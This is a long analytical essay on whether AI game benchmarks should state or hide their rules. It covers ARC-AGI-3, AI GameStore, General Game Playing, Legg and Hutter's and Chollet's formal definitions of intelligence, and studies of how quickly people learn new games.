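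Some rules are much harder to find than the function of a button. A newcomer can't learn *en passant* from games in which the chance to capture that way never comes up. A version of chess without this rule would look identical to ordinary chess until a pawn reached the right position, so before then no player could work out by reasoning which version they were playing. If the chance arose in one game in twenty, there would be a 60% probability that it never came up in a ten-game match.

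A player who suspected that the en passant rule existed could set up the position and try the capture. But they would have little reason to suspect it, because in every other capture the capturing piece lands on the square of the piece it takes.

### When players can find the rules

A player who is not told the rules can easily find out what the buttons do by trying them, but cannot easily discover *en passant* that way. Missing information therefore does not always make players fail. In DiG-bench, for example, at least one person solved each of the 70 games on a first attempt, and Opus 5 won 50 of them without the rules.

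One public DiG-bench game shows how players can discover a hidden rule. The player has learned to build a bridge, but then meets a barrier three times as thick, and the bridge is too short. Standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. Nobody has explained this rule, but a player who looks for it in the right way will find it in the game's practice area, where experiments do not use up the level's limited steps.

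Some models fail mostly because they don't have the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 DiG-bench games without the rules and 69 with them. But it could have learned the rules by playing, as people did. Its failure to do so shows that it lacks some ability, whether or not we call that ability intelligence.

ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could often tell which action had caused a change but did not infer a general rule from it. They sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked. Explaining the rules would probably have helped, but the models also failed to use information they already had.

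This also undermines the claim that a score can't rank ability if it depends on missing information. When all players start without the rules and can discover them, the score partly ranks them by how well they discover them. Luck and experience make the ranking less accurate, as the buttons show. ARC Prize found at least one level where an early choice, made before a player could know better, made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. Partly for this reason, it stopped comparing players with the second-best person on each level and now uses the median person.

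The objection is much stronger when playing the game gives no clue to the missing information. This happens with arbitrary conventions that rarely come up and with hidden scoring. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, completing a level does not in itself reveal that extra moves lower the score.

### New games with the rules explained

A tester who distrusts hidden rules can avoid them without going back to chess, by choosing a game the player has never seen and explaining it in full. The player then can't fail because of an unstated rule or succeed by remembering thousands of earlier games. Three projects take roughly this approach, though for reasons other than the argument above.

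The International General Game Playing Competition began in 2005. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes the competition's goal as creating programs that learn to play many different games well from the rules alone. In its announcement, *General Game Playing Competition*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) promised that entrants would learn nothing about the games beforehand except broad categories, such as the number of players.

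The organisers write the rules in a formal logical language. For noughts and crosses, they specify that the board starts with nine blank cells, that players may mark a blank cell on their turn, and how each mark changes the board. They also define when the game ends and award 100 points for a line, 50 for a full board without one and 0 if the opponent gets a line. A central computer sends this description to the programs without the game's name, gives them a fixed time to study it, and then sets a time limit for each move.

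Hiding the rules forces the program to do work that Deep Blue's engineers did in advance. Programmers who don't know the game can't tell their program what a queen is worth. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reports that the first generation of programs concentrated on maximising the number of available moves, a rule of thumb that works in many games and that Shannon had included in his chess estimate. A program could still win mainly by searching quickly, so a good result raises some of the doubts that people had about Deep Blue, although the program's skill is not confined to one game.

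Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a version in plain English, called the Gardner test after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. The tester reveals the rules only when play begins. Suitable games include Connect Four, Hex and Gardner's own variations, such as noughts and crosses in which the first player to complete a line loses. The article contrasts the test with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero needs the rules before it starts training, and can't handle a game it has not trained on.

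A system fails the Gardner test if it breaks any rule. The article is mainly about safety and calls for AI systems that follow rules exactly in areas such as finance and national security. This standard is too harsh as a measure of intelligence. If errors are independent and occur at the rates recorded on ChessBenchLLM, Claude Fable 5.2 would get through a 40-move game without an illegal attempt about 48% of the time, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct about 85% of the time. The standard would favour the older model, although Claude Fable 5.2 has the higher chess rating and is far more capable at other work.

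### A hundred adapted phone and computer games

The third project, *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), is the largest experiment of the three. It argues that a good test of general intelligence is how well a system learns to play games that people designed for other people. The researchers started with 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and popular independent games from the online game shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then used a language model to judge which could work as short, scored games. Another model wrote simplified versions of the final 100, which the researchers played and had corrected until they were satisfied.

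The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the game paused after each second of play while the model chose its next actions. Each prompt contained a description of the game, recent screenshots and the model's own notes.

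The best model, GPT-5.2, reached about 8% of the median human score, and the models took at least 12 times as long as people. These are 2025 models, so the size of the gap is out of date.

GPT-5.2's 8% is a geometric mean, so it does not mean that the model typically played 8% as well as a person. Ying and colleagues set the median human score on each game to 100, counted anything below 1 as 1, then multiplied the 100 scores together and took the 100th root. A few very low scores pull this kind of average down sharply. A model that scored 25 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35 would get about 8, whereas its ordinary average would be about 17. The real results were similar, with models scoring below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games and mostly between 10% and 30% on the rest.

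The game descriptions leave some mechanics for the player to discover, so the games don't purely test play with known rules. The researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 for how much discovery it required, where 0 means that all the rules are stated or obvious. The average was 0.52, and discovery was the main demand in only three games. Models did no better on the four games that mainly required planning, where they averaged 3.6% of the human score, than on those three, where they averaged 4.2%. The comparison is rough with so few games, but hidden rules can't account for most of the gap between models and humans.

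Slow reactions do not explain the models' low scores either, since the models did about as badly on games that required little timing. The harness may explain part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5% on the ten public games when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while Opus 4.5 scored 5.9% with the standard harness. Both the model and the harness differed, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

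Some evidence suggests that scores on these games reflect broader ability. The models' ranking correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from other benchmarks. But the test included only seven models, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant, so their order could easily change if the researchers repeated it.

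One failure that Ying and colleagues describe is hard to blame on missing information. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids into tubes, players can pour a liquid only onto the same colour. People often tried a forbidden pour at first and stopped when it did not work, while GPT-5.2 often kept repeating it.

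## The case that working out the rules is the test of intelligence

A player who keeps repeating a pour that the game has disallowed is not learning from the failed attempts. On the third view of games, an intelligence test should look for this kind of failure. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as the ability to learn new things. Kamradt argues that programs that win at chess and Go fall short of this because they can't learn English.

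Two formal definitions of intelligence make the idea precise. Their inventors disagree about whether intelligence should be measured relative to humans, but both definitions concern players who face tasks they do not know in advance.

### Playing without knowing which game it is

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten psychological definitions and reduced them to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game. They take turns. The environment sends an observation and a number called the reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's intelligence is then

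Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here Υ (upsilon) is the score and π is the agent. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A game whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and at 20 bits the weight is about one in a million.

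The agent can use only its history of observations, rewards and actions. Nobody tells it which environment it is in or what earns a reward. Legg and Hutter considered explaining the goal in words, but many agents would not understand them, so they use rewards, as an animal trainer does. An environment could present its rules as text in the first observation, but the agent would still have to work out what the text meant and whether it was true.

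One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two buttons that pays out whenever the player presses a different button from last time. The payment available halves each turn. The rule is simple, but a player who presses the same button twice before starting to alternate collects only half of what they would have collected by alternating from the start. Legg and Hutter want speed to matter because someone who solves a hard problem at once may have met it before, and someone who solves it eventually may have tried every possibility.

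They argue that Deep Blue's intelligence is very low by this measure. It does extremely well in chess, an environment with a small weight, and badly in almost every other. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

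Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could change which of two agents ranks higher, but both agents would still have to work out which environment they were in.

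Legg and Hutter also admit a problem that supports the critics of hidden rules. When rewards are the only guidance, a test cannot separate learning what the task is from solving it, as with the chess newcomer who had to guess the goal.

### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) starts by objecting to tests of skill at known games, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like by using either their own intelligence or training data.

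In the first case, a programmer works out how to solve the problem and writes the solution down as a program. Such a program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. For example, a 1960s program called ANALOGY answered geometric questions like those in IQ tests, but in Chollet's view its programmer had really taken the test.

To show how data can replace intelligence, Chollet imagines a system with a table that stores a good action for each of an enormous number of situations. In a new situation, the system looks up the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game, but it would still fail in any situation unlike those in its table. OpenAI Five, a real system, had some of the same weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it,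 people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win.

Chollet uses this argument to explain why chess misled people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person's skill at it suggests a general ability to learn, but a machine's skill does not. Even for people, the inference is weaker than Chollet suggests, because chess skill is only weakly linked to fluid reasoning. The argument is also a reply to the complaint that critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. Chollet would say that the intelligence behind Deep Blue was that of the engineers who built it.

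### What stating the rules does to Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three terms are each a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of this program that the system's starting knowledge supplies. Experience is the relevant new information that arrives during practice, and information the system fails to absorb counts again if it reappears. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice. The full formula averages over the different ways practice might go and over all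 the tasks in a chosen range, giving more weight to tasks the tester values.

The formula does not include rule cards, but an invented example shows how they would affect the result. Suppose the shortest good program for a game is 100 bits long, and two players each start with 20 of those bits. The quick learner needs to see each of the other 80 bits once, while the slow learner needs to see each one three times, which counts as 240 bits of experience. The rules make up 50 of the 80 bits. The tester can leave the players to discover the rules or print them on a card, which even the slow learner absorbs in one reading. A programmer can also build the rules into both players beforehand. The rules then count as priors and leave less to work out, so assume that generalisation difficulty falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If both players reach a skill of 1, the results are as follows.

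| Rules | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience: quick / slow | Score: quick / slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 0.60 / 0.23 |
| On a card | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 1.4 | 0.60 / 0.38 |
| Built in | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.20 / 0.13 |

Building the rules in lowers both scores, because the programmer has done part of the work. The card helps the slow learner but leaves the quick learner's score unchanged, since the quick learner gets the same information either way. The quick learner scores 2.6 times as much as the slow one with hidden rules, but only 1.6 times as much with a card. So a tester who wants to tell them apart has a reason to hide the rules, although anything else that players had to learn from experience would also separate them.

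The formula has a stranger consequence for chess, because it measures information but not computing time. Although no computer could finish the search, a short program containing the rules could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible game. A system that starts with the rules therefore already has nearly all the information it needs, and the generalisation difficulty of perfect chess is close to zero. Taken literally, the formula implies that almost all the difficulty of chess lies in finding out the rules.

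That can't explain why chess is hard for people or for real computers. Two players who know the same rules can differ widely in how well they choose among possibilities that neither has time to examine. Chollet acknowledges that a definition could also include efficient use of computing, time or energy, but he left these out because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful target for research. He also doesn't present his definition of intelligence as the "one true" one. His formula supports testing how well systems learn, but it doesn't show that planning with known rules takes no intelligence.

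### From grid puzzles to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solvers get three attempts at an answer but can't otherwise experiment. Chollet listed this as a weakness. He suggested letting solvers ask for new examples and measuring how much feedback they needed before they could answer reliably.

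ARC-AGI-3 lets players experiment. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the benchmark points to the gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations.

Every game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any of the 4,096 cells. The game waits for the player to act, so quick reactions don't help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model receives the grid as colour numbers and a set of legal actions at each step, with no list of objects and no reward for partial progress.

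The system prompt is five short sentences that tell the model to win and explain little more than how to submit an action and what text will carry over to the next turn. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Kamradt explains that ARC Prize does not want to reward "human intelligence baked into the prompt". This applies Chollet's argument about programmers to the people who write instructions for models.

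The designers also tried to keep acquired knowledge out of the games. The Core Knowledge they allow covers objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with purposes. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go".

Each game also has to differ from the others and from existing video games. In practice, the designers counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This standard is lenient. If each solution takes 100 lines and the two share 80, a combined program needs about 120 lines instead of 200. That is only 40% shorter, so the pair would pass despite being very similar.

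Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers therefore teach the rules without words.

The designers also checked that players could not win by luck. Programs pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and every level after the tutorial had to remain unbeaten. The designers' limit for a random player was one win in 10,000 attempts. Tutorials can be easier, and a random player wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

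A program could still search through many possibilities without understanding the game, as the two best entries in an early competition did. This is one reason the score depends on action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs to complete a level it has not seen before. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a stand-in for the economical use of data, time, computing power and risk. It is a poor stand-in for computing power, because private reasoning does not count as an action, and a model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

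### Four abilities in one score

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the benchmark is meant to test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe one of the benchmark's games in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. The player can slide tiles sideways, and wins by lining up the cells whose colour matches a single cell at the bottom of the screen, which is yellow in their example.

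Exploration means acting to get information, such as pressing a key and seeing a tile slide. Modelling means turning what happened into a general rule that predicts the effect of later moves. Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for. In this game, the player has to notice the lone yellow cell and guess that the other yellow cells should form a line. Planning and execution means finding a sequence of moves that lines up the cells, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

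ARC-AGI-3 requires players to plan, as chess does, but they also have to work out the rules. This brings back the problem Legg and Hutter noticed. A player who never thinks of lining up the yellow cells and one who thinks of it but can't work out the moves will both fail the level.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as partly a matter of the agent's "own intrinsic drive". That seems too strong, because the model is told in its prompt to win, and the game moves on to the next level when the model completes one. Reaching the next level works like a reward in Legg and Hutter's sense. These rewards are rare, and the model has to find out which states earn them.

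### Learning how a new world works

Ying and colleagues, including Chollet, base their case for new games on research into human learning. They argue that people adapt quickly because they build world models, which are internal representations of an environment's objects, rules and causes. People can use such a model to imagine what an action would do before trying it. Ying and colleagues think that tests of AI should measure how efficiently a system builds a model of an unfamiliar environment, and that most existing tests measure what the system learned beforehand from large datasets.

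They describe the process using Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, under which a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to how strongly it predicted what happened. One of their examples comes from AutumnBench, a set of small grid worlds with hidden mechanics. In one of these worlds, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. Suppose a player starts with two equally likely explanations, that the blocks lower the balloon or that it sinks at random on half of all turns. The player adds three blocks, and the balloon sinks each time. The first explanation predicted this with certainty and the second gave it a probability of 1/8, so the first now has a probability of 8/9.

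But adding more blocks cannot rule out a third explanation, that the balloon sinks every turn whether or not a block is added. To test that, the player has to wait a turn without adding one. Ying and colleagues consider this sort of deliberate experiment essential to learning efficiently. General knowledge also helps, because the learner can use it to judge from the start which explanations are plausible. For example, someone who moves to a new city needs a new mental map but can keep their understanding of physics.

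AutumnBench also separates finding the rules from winning. Players first explore without a goal or reward. They then have to fill in a hidden part of a scene, spot an event that breaks the rules, and plan a way to reach a given state. A player who does well at the first two tasks and badly at planning has probably understood the world but can't use that understanding to reach a goal, which a single ARC-AGI-3 score can't show.

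Ying and colleagues want some games to offer no instructions and others to include written explanations, demonstrations or characters to imitate, because people learn in those ways too. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that a tester who explains the rules has already done the part that requires intelligence, since understanding an explanation and using it well are also forms of learning.

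They acknowledge two further difficulties. The first is that a game stops being new once players have learned it, so a benchmark needs a steady supply of new games. They suggest generating these continually, for example by changing the rules or aims of existing games. The second is that it is unclear whether players need a world model. A system trained on enough varied data might adapt by recognising patterns, without any explicit picture of how the game works. Winning would then be evidence that the system had adapted, but not that it had understood the rules. ARC Prize found that models sometimes completed levels without learning how the game worked, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

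### Does "core" knowledge favour people?

Chollet wanted tests to rely on inborn human knowledge so that people and machines could start on equal terms. But such tests may favor people, who have that knowledge from birth.

Some of the evidence for this worry comes from Chollet. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are also good at puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three and practically helpless in four. ARC-AGI-3 uses flat grids, where people are at their best. Legg and Hutter's measure would also include all the other environments, and they wondered whether people would score so highly on it compared with some learning programs.

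Chollet replies that no mind is good at everything. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A tester therefore has to choose a range of problems, and Chollet thinks the problems that matter to people are the only range anyone can currently assess meaningfully. Ying and colleagues add that AI systems will have to adapt to a world that people built, and that games people find intuitive allow a direct comparison with human players.

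These are good reasons for testing human-like intelligence, which Chollet says is his aim. They do not show that a machine with a low score would learn badly in environments that people find baffling. Chollet concedes that a system with less inborn knowledge than people would be at a disadvantage.

Language models bring far more knowledge to the test than a newborn child could. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take a test of this kind. ARC Prize tests them anyway, using new games without words or symbols so that the extra knowledge won't help. Some of it may still help. For example, the idea that lining up matching colours might win a game seems to come from experience of puzzles, and it is not on any list of inborn knowledge. The tutorial level reduces this advantage, because every player who finishes it has seen at least one way to win.

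### Is finding rules only one ability among many?

Even a fair test of rule-finding might measure only part of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of it.

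ARC Prize's staff largely agree that the test is incomplete. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk that a perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly the ability to learn and do whatever people can. He said people could be confident that AGI did not exist as long as the benchmark remained unsolved.

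This reply makes sense, but it would apply equally well to any task that people can do and machines can't, such as folding laundry, so it gives no reason to think that finding rules is especially central to intelligence. It also matters less as scores rise. Donkers doubted that a big AI company could solve the benchmark with money and computing power. The best models scored below 1% at its launch, but less than six months later ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

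Chollet's more ambitious reply is that reading, specialised knowledge and other acquired abilities are products of learning, so a system that learns efficiently should be able to acquire them. He therefore considers the ability to learn more basic than the others and thinks a test should concentrate on it. If he is right, scores on hidden-rule games should predict how quickly systems learn quite different skills.

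In 2019 Chollet admitted that nobody had established this kind of predictive power for his own test. He said his hopes for it might prove as wrong as Allen Newell's 1973 expectation that progress in computer chess would lead to progress on broader abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* now credits the first ARC benchmark with identifying an important advance, because scores rose sharply when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length, and such models later became very useful for programming. That is encouraging, but a single jump shared by a whole generation of models is little evidence that the better of two models at finding rules will also learn something else faster.

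## How quickly people learn the rules of a new game

Both sides in the dispute over hidden rules point to how quickly people learn games. The ARC Prize Foundation says that ordinary people can solve its games without instructions, so a capable machine should be able to as well. Critics can reply that people learn most games by having someone explain them. Being told the rules is different from having to work them out, so evidence that people learn quickly one way is weak evidence that they learn quickly the other way.

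### What "100% solvable" means

The main evidence on players who aren't told the rules comes from the ARC-AGI-3 study of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game and the same information as the models. ARC Prize paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Nobody mentioned AI testing to them. Players were supposed to wrap up each game after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30.

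ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished every level of each game. Developers had to revise or drop any candidate game that fewer than two people finished, so the figure for the published games would have been 100% however hard people found the candidates. The rule also lets through some games that most people can't finish. If each person has a 20% chance of finishing a game, it would pass with a panel of ten about 62% of the time. If each person has a 10% chance, it would pass about 26% of the time.

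The results for the 25 public games give a better idea of how an ordinary person does. People played these games 342 times and finished them 145 times, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but giving every game equal weight only raises the average to 45%. In 19 of the 25 games, at least half the players failed to finish. The table shows three of the games.

| Game | Plays | Full solves | Levels | Levels completed by the ten who got furthest |
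|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 |

The low solve rates of ka59 and bp35 mean different things. Most people who played bp35 evidently learned a lot about it, since at least ten of the 14 completed six or more levels. In ka59, half the players completed five or more levels, while the other half completed at most one, including three who never finished the tutorial.

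Some people who failed might have succeeded with more patience. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the median successful attempt across all the candidate games took 8.1 minutes, and the median unsuccessful one took 5.9. Most people who failed had therefore stopped long before the time limit, perhaps because they thought they might earn $5 sooner by trying another game. The researchers excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, but they probably did not detect everyone who gave up early.

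The designers made the public games easier on purpose. They describe the 110 private games as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI", so their solve rate is probably below 42%.

When the benchmark came out, ARC Prize contrasted 100% for people with less than 1% for the best models. The two numbers measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people in a panel could finish, while a model's score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people who succeeded. The forum user momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize stated its rule openly.

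### How long it takes to notice a rule

A record of someone's moves doesn't show when they understood the game, so Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers analysed 144 completed games by 64 people. For each rule, such as "clicking a green support removes it", they noted when it first affected the game and when the player first showed they understood it.

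The average gap was about 91 actions. Once players knew all the main rules of a level, they needed another 95 actions on average to finish it. Language models with harnesses designed for this kind of game took 24 and 49 actions, respectively. So people who succeed at these games often see a rule operate many times before they grasp it, and on this measure they are slower than these models.

The comparison between people and models is rough. Liu and colleagues asked people for detailed commentary and told them that speed mattered less. A person may also understand a rule well before mentioning it, whereas a model's written notes make it easier to tell when it discovered a rule. The selection of players probably made the human results better than the average person's would be, because players had to finish a practice game within ten minutes to take part, and the researchers kept only completed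 games.

The recordings also show how people find rules. Of the actions people took at least partly to gain information, 49% tested a specific idea and 41% explored something unfamiliar without a particular idea in mind. One player said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, then clicked on them and tried jumping a green object across them. Liu and colleagues also counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal, and the players got past 916 of them.

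People may need few moves partly because they see the game as a picture. When Battleday and colleagues made text imitations of five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, they did not find the human advantage in number of steps.

### People who know the rules but have never played

The most detailed evidence on players who are told the rules comes from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study used 121 two-player board games, almost all of them new to the participants. The games are variations on noughts and crosses that differ in board size and in the number of pieces needed in a row. Some have other rule changes, such as not counting diagonal lines or making the first player to complete a line lose.

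In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules of some games and, without playing a match, estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. They had to consider each game for at least a minute and could try out moves on an empty board. For 78 of the games, the researchers could calculate what would happen if both sides played perfectly. These results accounted for 62% of the variation in people's average estimates, so people could judge a game quite well before playing it. Another 246 people judged how much fun the games would be.

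In the second experiment, 302 people played one another. Each person played five new games once, plus ordinary noughts and crosses, and earned 50 cents for every win. In the third, 314 people watched recordings of these matches and predicted the next move at three points in each.

Collins and colleagues explain the results with a computer model called the Intuitive Gamer, which looks only one move ahead. It gives each possible move points for extending the player's own line, blocking the opponent's line, and being near the centre. In a game where the aim is four in a row, making a line of three is worth 2³ = 8 points before weighting, stopping the opponent from making one is worth 2^2.5, or about 5.7, and completing a line of four is worth 2⁵ = 32. The model then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To estimate whether a game is fair, it simulates about six games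 against itself and uses the results.

The Intuitive Gamer, a simple model, accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgements of fairness. Noise in the answers limited any model to about 82%. A version that searched about five moves ahead accounted for 65%, and one that moved at random accounted for 47%. The Intuitive Gamer also best described people's actual moves in 37 of the 41 games. It did badly on games where completing a line loses, and late in a game, deeper search fitted people's moves about as well.

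The newcomer who knows the rules of chess but thinks only one move ahead therefore seems to play like most beginners. Such players have goals and block obvious threats, but they miss a move that lets the opponent threaten to win in two places at once. Collins and colleagues leave open whether their explanation extends to chess or Go, where it is much harder to see which moves bring a player closer to winning.

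Players in this study who were told the rules also had a great deal of other help. Nearly everyone has played noughts and crosses, and anyone who has will know to build lines and block them. In early trials some people were unsure which lines counted, so the researchers added a sentence to the rules saying that horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines all did.

### What an explanation is worth

Everyone in Collins and colleagues' study knew the rules, so the study can't show how much difference knowing them makes. To measure that, researchers have to give the same game to players who were told the rules and players who weren't.

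*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared the average scores of three groups in their first game of Frostbite, a 1980s video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The first group knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. The second read the original instruction manual and answered questions about it before playing, and the third watched a short video of someone playing fairly well.

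| Preparation | People | Average first score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Reading the manual raised the average first score about fivefold, an advantage equal to only a few minutes of practice. Players who had not read it typically reached about 1,000 points after five minutes. In three of the four Atari games tested, people took no more than 15 minutes to reach the level of a professional games tester who had practised each game for two hours.

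A score taken after 15 minutes shows much more about what people can learn by playing than a very early score, which mostly shows who has read the manual. This matters for ARC-AGI-3 because its score includes the early moves, where information makes the most difference.

A later experiment with ten games found a smaller effect. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, gave 120 people new video games in which every object was a coloured square. The third who had no help needed a median of 4 attempts, and the third who read advice from an earlier player needed 2.25. Unlike a manual, this advice was often incomplete. Only 64% of the messages mentioned how to win, and 11% contained mistakes. One player read a false warning about harmless green blocks and avoided them for the first three attempts.

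Advice helped most when a game had obscure rules or several dangers, and least when it mainly required quick finger movements. In the hardest game to figure out, players had to combine objects to make new ones. About a quarter of the players given no advice tested combinations systematically and did well, but 40% completed fewer than two of the four levels. The median player without advice still solved nine of the ten games. An average therefore doesn't show how much people differed, though all of them learned quickly compared with most AI systems of the time.

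Researchers can also tell players everything about a game except one rule. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) asked people to clear a board by putting each piece into one of four buckets. Players knew how the game worked but not which pieces each bucket would accept. In the basic versions, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about one in a million. The researchers took ten correct moves in a row as a sign that a player had learned the rule, and this is less ambiguous than a failed level in ARC-AGI-3.

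### What people know before the first move

People who haven't been told a game's rules still bring a lifetime of experience to it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much that experience helps. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, collects a key and reaches a door. They told players to finish quickly using the arrow keys but did not explain the goal. They then changed how the game looked or worked, and gave each version to a different group of 120 people.

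| Change to the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need a new sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
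| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing | About 20 | 40 |

All of these except the ladder version have the same rules and the same shortest route to the door. Yet people took about 11 times as long when they couldn't use what they knew about how things look. The real slowdown was probably greater, because many people gave up on the last version, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

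In the original version, players could infer much of what the instructions left out from the pictures, and nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. A test that shows a key and a locked door therefore doesn't hide the goal from players who have used a key before.

To check whether the disguises had simply made the screen more confusing, Dubey and colleagues ran a learning program with no knowledge of keys or ladders on simplified versions of the game. The program did about equally well on most versions, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Part of the human slowdown on that version may therefore have had a cause other than people being unable to use what they already knew.

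In the Frostbite study, researchers also blurred the birds and fish so that people couldn't recognise them, and the average first score hardly changed (417, compared with 356 for the normal game). This seems to contradict the results above, but people could still recognise the ice, water and igloo. Knowing about real birds is also little use in a game where a bird can push a person around, whereas the key and the door in Dubey and colleagues' game behaved as people expected.

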